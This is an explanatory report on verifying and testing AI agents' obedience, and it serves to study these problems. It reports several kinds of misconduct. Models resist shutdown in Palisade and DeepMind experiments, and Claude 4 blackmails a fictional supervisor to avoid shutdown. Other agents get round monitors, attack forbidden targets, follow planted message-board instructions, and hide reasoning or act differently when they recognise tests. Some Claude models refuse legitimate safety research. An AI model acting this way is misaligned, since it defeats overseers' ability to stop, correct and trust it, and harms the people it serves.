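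The threats that worry AI researchers most involve human bodies and minds, which are much harder to model than a landing computer. One possible application that Dalrymple and colleagues list is checking that a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture, using a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that such a model would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Current simulations support his view that the gap is large, though not his specific figure. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, deliberately simplified bacterial cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and a new virus may do its damage over weeks.

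Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. That is right, but for a new virus the guarantee might be too weak to use. They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must live in a world that someone can model accurately. This reply is less convincing, because a planner only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take. The planner's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

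Their last reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model merely makes them explicit. So a critic who rejects the pump's proof because it assumes the sensor is accurate would have to reject a test of the pump for the same kind of reason. The point is sound, and it means a formal model is useful even when it falls short of a guarantee, because an inspector who reads that the proof assumes the sensor is accurate to within 2% knows exactly what to test.

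They suggest that engineers avoid predicting human behaviour. The model can instead allow a person to do anything within a stated set of behaviours, and the verifier then has to show that the system stays safe in each case. This works well when the system can cope with whatever people do, as when a pump must stay within its limit whichever buttons a visitor presses. An agent that gives advice is harder to verify this way. If the model allows a reader to act on any sentence in any way, hardly any sentence is provably harmless, and the verifier would have to reject almost everything the agent writes.

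### Proving the software around the network

The neural network inside an agent is a separate obstacle. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she accepts that it may not be possible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She favours certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The inequality showing that the drug in the patient's body stays below 20 mg is a very simple example. For a power grid, one AI would search for a function with a similar property, and a small, trusted program would check it.

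Engineers can also replace the network with a program they can verify. In *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, Tegmark described an automatic method that turned a network trained to add numbers into a Python program that did the same job. His team then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He called it a toy example. It is unclear whether anyone could extract a readable program from a network that writes essays or manages a warehouse.

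The most practical reply is to do as the pump's engineers did, leaving the network alone and proving facts about the software between it and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect early successes with such devices as remote kill switches and chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. These correspond to two of the three parts of control, limiting an agent and stopping it. A proof that a command cuts the power to a machine holds for a network of any size running there, but it does not cover a copy of the agent on another machine or harm that the agent does through permitted actions.

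People who rely on a proof must also know that it applies to the system they are using. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for certificates that rival companies or states could check with very little trust in each other. But someone who uses an AI over the internet cannot see which program is running, and even an inspector in the data centre would struggle to confirm that each chip matches its design. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

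### What people have verified by 2026

Verified software already exists and has withstood attack. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. In HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, experienced attackers failed to break verified components, including seL4, in real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with a crew. But according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one line per person per day.

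AI is reducing the effort this takes. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark in which Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a system for the Rust language and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. Later models may well do better.

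The benchmark supplied the specifications, however, and making proofs easier to produce does not make a specification complete. ARIA warns that a specification may leave something out and that its assumptions may fail in use. Ammann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. If an untrusted AI also drafts the specification, it may leave out a safety requirement, and a checker will still certify an unsafe program that meets the specification as written.

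Safeguarded AI has moved away from its original goal. Dalrymple launched the £59 million programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes that timely international agreement on such a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems because progress in frontier AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

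The programme's published results so far are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The May thesis sets out goals for tools and applications but names no finished system that the programme has verified. Outside the programme, the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that AI scientists agreed in 2025, states that such methods cannot yet give strong assurance about frontier systems.

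The new focus is cybersecurity, with £20 million for three to six teams that will build software with proofs of its main security properties, and an independent team that will attack it. ARIA notes that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An agent with that ability could use such a flaw to escape from the software that confines it. Verifying that software would remove many of these flaws, but it would not stop an agent from persuading an employee to let it out. ARIA estimates that attacks that rely on neither deceiving people nor tampering with suppliers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

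Work was due to begin on 1 September 2026, in eight-week cycles with six weeks of building, one of attack and one of review. On that timetable, the first attacks on the new software would take place in mid-October 2026.

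## How much failure-free testing can prove

The most practical proofs cover the software around an AI agent, not the neural network inside it. To find out how the network behaves, developers run the agent many times and count its failures. Suppose testers order an agent to stop during each of 300 tasks, and it stops every time. Its failure rate may be zero, but an agent that ignored one order in a thousand would also pass this test about three times out of four. The testers therefore need to know how high the failure rate could still be.

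### The rule of three

If the agent fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, it completes n trials without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without failure, the upper limit on p is 3/300, or 1%.

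The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 series of 300 trials would be free of failures. The chance that the rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the trials.

Each tenfold cut in the limit takes ten times as many trials. A limit of one in 10,000 needs 30,000 trials without failure, and a limit of one in a million needs 3 million. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

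Long tasks require very low failure rates per action, because small chances of failure add up. A 0.01% chance of failure per action grows to about 63% over 10,000 independent actions. To keep the chance of failure for the whole task to 1%, the rate per action must be about one in a million, which takes 3 million failure-free actions to support. That equals 300 complete tasks of 10,000 actions, so counting actions instead of tasks does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

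### A billion hours without a catastrophe

The rule of three requires about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years, to show that a system meets the usual aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 drew this conclusion for safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for more than a million years before its first failure. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

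Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failure. On their assumptions, the observer should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer must therefore have already watched a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more.

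An observer who has good reason to trust the program before testing it needs less testing, but must have other evidence for that trust. The developer's record could provide some. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that had released eight agents without losing control of any could claim a 90% chance of keeping control of the ninth, and only if the ninth resembled the others.

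Fixing faults as they appear is also slow. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds frequent faults early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without failure before they can trust the repaired system. This is a serious problem for AI agents, because retraining a model adjusts numbers throughout its network and may change behaviour unrelated to the fault.

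Airliner certification does not avoid this problem. The limit of one in a billion, as Littlewood and Strigini reported it, excluded software faults. The aviation software standard of the time set no numerical limit for them because its drafters had found no method of estimating software errors that they could trust enough. Certifiers relied instead on evidence of good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient to support claims of such low failure rates.

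Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the method of judging its results could be trusted. Developers of AI agents can also run huge numbers of simulated tasks, and they face the same doubt about how well those tasks represent real use.

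### How agents strain the assumptions

A limit of 3/n is valid only if the test conditions match real use, the trials are independent, the testers notice every failure, and the system behaves in tests as it does in use.

Matching test conditions to real use is difficult even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program's reliability varies from one user to another, and that nobody could calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another. An agent's environment may include any web page, any message from a stranger and any tool its owner adds next month. People trying to misuse the agent also change their approach when one fails. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that testers should therefore study agents as scientists study animals, by deliberately changing their surroundings and watching how their behaviour changes. This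 would reveal more than a single score, but it would not give testers a representative sample of situations nobody has met yet.

Trials are often not fully independent. Suppose the 300 tasks consist of ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario. The testers then have only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is about 26% instead of 1%. Failures can also cluster once the agent is in use. If a web page contains hidden instructions that mislead one copy of an agent, it may mislead every copy that reads the page. Thousands of copies could then fail at about the same time, even if the testers estimated the average failure rate correctly.

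As with the drug pump's two ways of measuring the dose, multiplying the failure rates of an agent and its monitor gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli described an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version. An AI monitor trained on much the same data as the agent may fail on the same inputs. Testers who added a monitor to avoid running millions of tests would still have to run them on the combined system to confirm that joint failures are as rare as one in a million.

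Testers also have to notice failures. If they catch only half, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 trials with no observed failures is 2%, and if the agent conceals its worst failures, they may catch almost none of the ones that matter. Testers are more likely to miss failures when they score only results. Cherep and colleagues give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Testers who record only the discount will give both the same score.

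An agent can also cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. If the scoring program does not detect the shortcut, it records the failure as a success. Repeating the test would not correct the count, because the program would miss the shortcut each time.

### An agent that adapts to the test

The remaining assumption, that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use, fails if the agent can recognise a test and act on that knowledge. Experimenters have measured this evaluation awareness in current models. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, February 2026) analyses its effect on test evidence through a theorem on "normative indistinguishability". The theorem states that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish an aligned agent, which keeps to its rules everywhere, from one that keeps to them only under test.

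The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tests cover only a finite part of the agent's possible interactions.
2. An agent's actions can depend on a clue that it is under test.
3. There are two agents that act identically in every interaction the tests cover, and differently in some others.

The testers give both agents the same inputs, and the two agents are equally likely to make each response. Any given test record is therefore as likely with one agent as with the other, so no analysis of the records can tell the agents apart better than guessing.

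The proof is short because it assumes that two such agents exist, and the conclusion needs little more than that. The clue makes the result important in practice because it lets an agent behave well in any test it recognises, including one written after training has finished. Adding more tests of the same recognisable kind therefore doesn't help. Without the clue, an agent that misbehaved outside the tests would have to be lucky for the tests to miss all its bad behaviour.

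Santos-Grueiro illustrated this with simulated agents that had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. The safe bridge always had visible guardrails in the test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that represented real use. One agent always avoided the lava, while another took a risky shortcut whenever it saw too few guardrails. He ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

| Agent | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use |
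|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The second agent's eight failures in 100,000 tests would support a 95% upper limit of about 0.014%. Its failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that limit. The limit was correct for the test layouts, but it could not be used to predict how often the agent would fail on other layouts.

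He also derived a limit on how far an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and use. If the agent receives an amount of information I about which setting it is in, the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). An agent that receives no such information must behave the same way in both. But guaranteeing a difference of at most one in 10,000 requires I to be at most five billionths of a bit. By comparison, a clue that always reveals the test carries one bit. Making tests more realistic reduces the information available, but in practice nobody could show that so little remains.

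To show that a language model can contain such a switch, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, further on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output "refuse" if its instructions stated that it was under evaluation and "comply" if they stated that it was in use. It chose correctly on every new question. When he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it chose correctly in only 15.9% of cases, mostly because it no longer produced either answer. Testers might therefore expose a switch this crude by varying their wording. He trained the switch in on purpose, so the experiment is not evidence that a model would develop one by itself.

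Santos-Grueiro recommends examining the model's internal states as well as testing its behavior, because identical behavior may come from different computations. He adds that current methods for examining internal states may not be reliable enough for a guarantee. He does not claim that tests are useless or that an agent that passes them must be deceiving its testers.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

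Even an agent that never adapts to tests may fail in ways too rare for testers to see. A typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send billions a day to widely used models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method from the AI company Anthropic for predicting failures across more queries than the test contains.

The method gets more information from each query. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that produced a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, either from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words or by repeating the query many times. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones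 and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

Suppose the worst query in a typical 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.034%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1.8%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 8 and 4, so the figure halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will be 2 for 10,000 queries and 1 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 14% and 37%. A danger barely visible in the test would then be likely to appear in use. To make a real forecast, Jones and colleagues plot the ten highest probabilities from the test on scales that turn such a pattern into a straight line, then fit a line and extend it.

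They tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries rather than only the worst ones.

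Jones and colleagues also forecast whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under many sets of instructions, for example to act as a medical or sales assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's answer to such a question may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

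A tenfold error is acceptable when developers are deciding which danger to work on first, but it is too large for a guarantee. If the forecast is one in 10,000, the true rate could easily be one in 1,000. The forecasts also have no stated margin of error, and because each line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual query can shift the result. Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect it to work for billions of queries but have not confirmed this.

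They also assumed that the queries in use come from the same source as those in the test. If an agent misbehaves only when it sees a clue that never occurs in the test, the ten worst test queries show no sign of the danger, and the line through them underestimates the risk. The method makes testing more efficient, but Santos-Grueiro's theorem still applies.

### Claims that testing can support

These limits weaken modest claims much less. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warned that engineers who merely follow a standard when they could quantify reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever proposing one numerical ceiling for all software. What testers can show depends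 on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

No system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes, so a useful claim must state exactly what it covers. No one can test the claim that "the agent is safe", but they can test whether the mechanism that cuts the agent's power works within ten seconds of a command. A power switch suits testing particularly well because it cannot recognise a test and its failures are easy to see. Operators also use it rarely, so its chance of failure per command matters more than its chance per hour.

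Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never assumed a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure for an off switch, and at one test a minute they would take about three weeks. Butler and Finelli acknowledged a similar exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, even their target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours would take only about 16 days of testing. They added that such systems are uncommon, and that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. Tests of an off switch, like a proof about one, would not cover a copy of the agent on another machine.

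Developers can also narrow the agent's task. An agent that sorts incoming invoices into five folders, with no access to payments or the internet, meets a limited range of situations, so testers can draw a fair sample from last year's invoices. The limit they calculate applies to that job. If the owner later allows the agent to pay the invoices, the old tests no longer cover what it does.

Staged release adds evidence from the conditions in which the agent is actually used. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent that has worked for t₀ hours without failure has about a 9% chance of failing at least once in a stage that adds a tenth as much use. If the next stage adds ten times as much, the chance is about 91%. Keeping each stage small relative to past use therefore limits the risk of failure in that stage. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini mentioned the option of setting less strict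 requirements early in a system's life, which they regarded as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

Monitoring makes each stage more informative. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries people send, and using it to forecast how much longer a release can continue at low risk. Because the data come from current use, changes in what people ask are less likely to make the forecast wrong, but it can still fail if an agent is waiting for an opportunity that has not yet arisen.

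Staged release works best for failures that people can notice and reverse, such as a misfiled invoice. If an agent copies itself to computers its owners cannot reach, the first failure may already be a loss of control, and fixing the fault before the next stage would be too late. Developers therefore need evidence that such a failure is unlikely before the first stage begins. Even if every assumption holds, 3,000 trials without a failure limit its probability only to about one in 1,000 per trial.

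## Laboratory experiments on whether agents obey limits and stop when told

Testers can find a common failure in a few trials, though they may need millions to rule out a rare one. Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents into artificial situations designed to bring out disobedience. Some agents kept working after an order to stop, some blackmailed a fictional supervisor, and some attacked systems they had no permission to touch. In several tests, the agents disobeyed in most runs. Researchers still disagree about why the agents behaved this way and what it implies for ordinary use.

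### An order to stop in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that first reported it in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer further problems.

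In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He does not find this surprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The more informative runs are those in which Schlatter and colleagues also told the models to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% even when told that the order "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

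The shutdown script ran on a computer where the model could interfere with it. The experiment therefore measured whether a model would leave the script alone, not whether people could have stopped the model from outside. An operator who gives an agent wide permissions on a computer should not rely on an off switch on the same computer.

### Disobedience or unclear instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority, not in order to survive. They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would prevent it from finishing. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that triggered the shutdown. Even a brief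 look around the computer first counted as a failure. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the model should comply by running the command again | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
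| No advance instruction, but the order comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer prompt settled the conflict between the task and the shutdown and included instructions on how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. With the clearer prompt, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the original environment provides little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned the unfinished task or the progress it would lose. They described the danger as one of accidents, in which ambiguous instructions lead an agent to do harm that neither it nor its user intended. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with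 a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and that bound applies only to the wording and environment they tested.

A Palisade researcher replied that the two groups largely agree. Palisade had never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and it also attributed the resistance mainly to a drive to complete the task. But in Palisade's tests, telling the models that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions had not eliminated resistance in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their environment and found them less effective than their own. Only one of the two specialist teams had written an order to stop that fully worked, and an ordinary user could not know in advance which wording would work.

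The remaining dispute is about how far instructions can be trusted as models improve. A critic of the DeepMind analysis argued that almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a more capable agent will find reasons to avoid shutdown whatever its task. Operators can forbid the bad behaviours they think of, but they will not think of every one. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that if developers can reliably set an agent's goals and limits in plain language, they can give it a general rule that overrides its task, which makes the worst dangers much easier to handle. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these can outweigh any advantage of staying switched on. The shutdown experiments do not settle the dispute, because they all used short tasks with little at stake.

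Thorstad also points out that Palisade's work is one study of one task, that no model could have done significant harm in it, and that most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons to doubt that the study supports fears of an existential catastrophe, which is the question he is addressing. The claim that today's agents reliably stop when told is much easier to test. Grok 4 ignored an instruction to comply in 72% of runs, which refutes the claim for that model, whatever the cause.

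### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested whether agents would harm the organisation they worked for. In its most famous scenario, an agent had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut the agent down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) reports that agents from all the leading providers resorted to blackmail, in up to 96% of cases.

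The blackmail is harder to explain as confusion about which instruction took priority, since the users' requests were harmless and nobody had asked for anything like it. Explicit warnings in the instructions did not fully prevent it. The scenario was contrived, though, because it put a threat to the agent and a secret about the person behind that threat into the same inbox, a combination that few office assistants will ever meet. The 96% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often agents blackmail people in general.

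In a write-up partly reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic also mentions corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use, with its own models or other companies'. It made that statement before the incidents of 2026.

Tests of some later models, in a different setting, gave more reassuring results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. Their study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Openly refusing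 a legitimate instruction is still a failure to follow it, but it is much less dangerous than secret sabotage because people can see it and give the work to someone else.

UK AISI warned that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success. Another difficulty is that the trials in such studies may not be independent. Testers often use a second AI model to play the agent's surroundings, writing the users' messages and the results of the agent's commands. If the agent refuses or seems to suspect a test, the second model can return to an earlier point and try another approach. One scenario may then produce several branches that share a beginning, so testers cannot simply enter the number of branches into the rule of three.

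### The precedent of the signing chimpanzees

The sharpest criticism of this research came from within AISI. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers took such moments as evidence that apes could form new expressions. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously cued Nim and that Nim mostly strung signs together until it got a treat, and funding for the field soon collapsed.

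Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** Researchers present striking transcripts without showing how often the behaviour occurs or how many set-ups they tried first.
- **Missing controls.** In one experiment, the instructions told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and the researchers then treated its attempts to disable oversight as scheming. Without a comparison run, nobody can tell whether the model disobeyed or did what the instructions demanded.
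- **Language that assumes intent.** Words such as "knows" and "wants" build a conclusion about the model's mind into the description of its behaviour.

Anthropic's write-up of the blackmail experiments illustrates the last problem. It attributed the harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and said the models chose them "independently and intentionally". The evidence is the models' actions and written reasoning, and researchers dispute whether that reasoning reflects what causes a model's behaviour.

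The Palisade researcher who answered Rajamanoharan and Nanda accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that readers are right to doubt an isolated example if they don't know how much searching it took to find. He said Palisade's result had appeared on roughly the second attempt, and the team had then varied the instructions and the environment to see when it persisted. But he agreed that researchers do not yet know how to use such examples to understand when and why models behave this way.

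The best shutdown experiments meet several of the other demands. They report rates across hundreds of runs and change one part of the instructions at a time. In one version, Gemini received the shutdown order after finishing its task, which is the kind of control the ape researchers lacked.

The criticism also matters more for some claims than for others. Researchers must exclude simpler explanations to show that an ape has language or that a model schemes, but they can show that an agent does not reliably obey with a single run in which it violated a clear instruction. The agent's motive does not affect that finding, although it matters a great deal for fixing the problem or predicting where it will appear next. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. They argue that models can learn deceit from human writing and that training can reward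 unintended behaviour.

### Asking a model how it would act

Researchers can study obedience with less effort by describing a situation to a language model and asking what it would do. Many widely used safety tests work this way. In one example, the model must imagine that it is a babysitter and choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers do not measure how an agent built on the same model would act.

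They illustrate the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent at work might find the same news in one email among chat messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and technical files. Nobody would point out the moral question or list the options. The agent would have to work out what the email meant for it, and copying itself would take many small steps, each of which might look harmless.

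Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite evidence that what models say can differ from what they do. Models that refuse a harmful request in conversation often carry it out when they run as agents, even if nobody has tried to break their safeguards. Models also change their answers when testers reword a question without changing its meaning. If those answers are opposite predictions of what the model would do in the same situation, at least one must be wrong.

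They describe this evidence as preliminary and treat the size of the gap as an open question. Their argument applies to broad conclusions about an agent's safety, so questionnaires can still be useful for other purposes, such as testing whether a model can predict human moral judgements. The shutdown and blackmail experiments partly avoid the problem because their agents issued commands and sent messages. But the companies and supervisors were fictional, so the results carry over to real use only if agents behave the same way in fictional and real situations.

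### Agents that recognise a test

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models told the two apart with high sensitivity. A more common method is to search the reasoning that a model writes before it acts for remarks about being tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had an AI model do this for the shutdown runs, and people checked a sample of its classifications. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, it considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the instructions said that it must comply, Gemini failed to do so in fewer runs, but it considered this question in 89% of them.

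In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported that this kind of reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Evaluation awareness can therefore change greatly during a model's training, so a test of an early version may not apply to the finished one.

Evaluation awareness reportedly rose further in OpenAI's 2026 models. The news site Forkast, citing the system card (safety report) that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that the model reasoned about its evaluation more often than GPT-5.5 had. The online publication Transformer reported much more evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

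OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Oversight gaming is the greater threat to a test, since a model that suspects a test but behaves as usual does not invalidate the result. A few days after publication, OpenAI removed a chart comparing models on the measure, to reduce confusion.

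Counts of how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning probably underestimate how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. A lower count could therefore mean that a model recognises fewer tests or only that it mentions them less often.

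Hiding every clue from an agent is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had placed in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Evaluation awareness weakens good results much more than bad ones. If an agent breaks its rules in half of its tasks in ordinary use and cannot recognise tests, it has only about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten in a row, so ten clean tests are strong evidence that an agent is not of this kind. If it instead recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it passes each test with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and ten in a row with a probability of about 60%. Ten clean tests are then very weak evidence. One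 failed test still disproves the claim that an agent never breaks its rules. Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes the extreme case, in which an agent recognises every test and no number of clean results helps.

Bad results can also mislead, because a model that mistakes a test for a puzzle or a game may do things that it would not do to real people. Gemini's reasoning about the "real challenge" suggests that this happened in some of the shutdown runs. A failure in the laboratory is therefore firm evidence that the agent can violate an instruction, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

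### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran a set of tests to compare how well Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol respect restrictions. It ran them without the additional safeguards that the released product has.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a monitor that had blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
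| Attacked a forbidden target while working on an extremely hard problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

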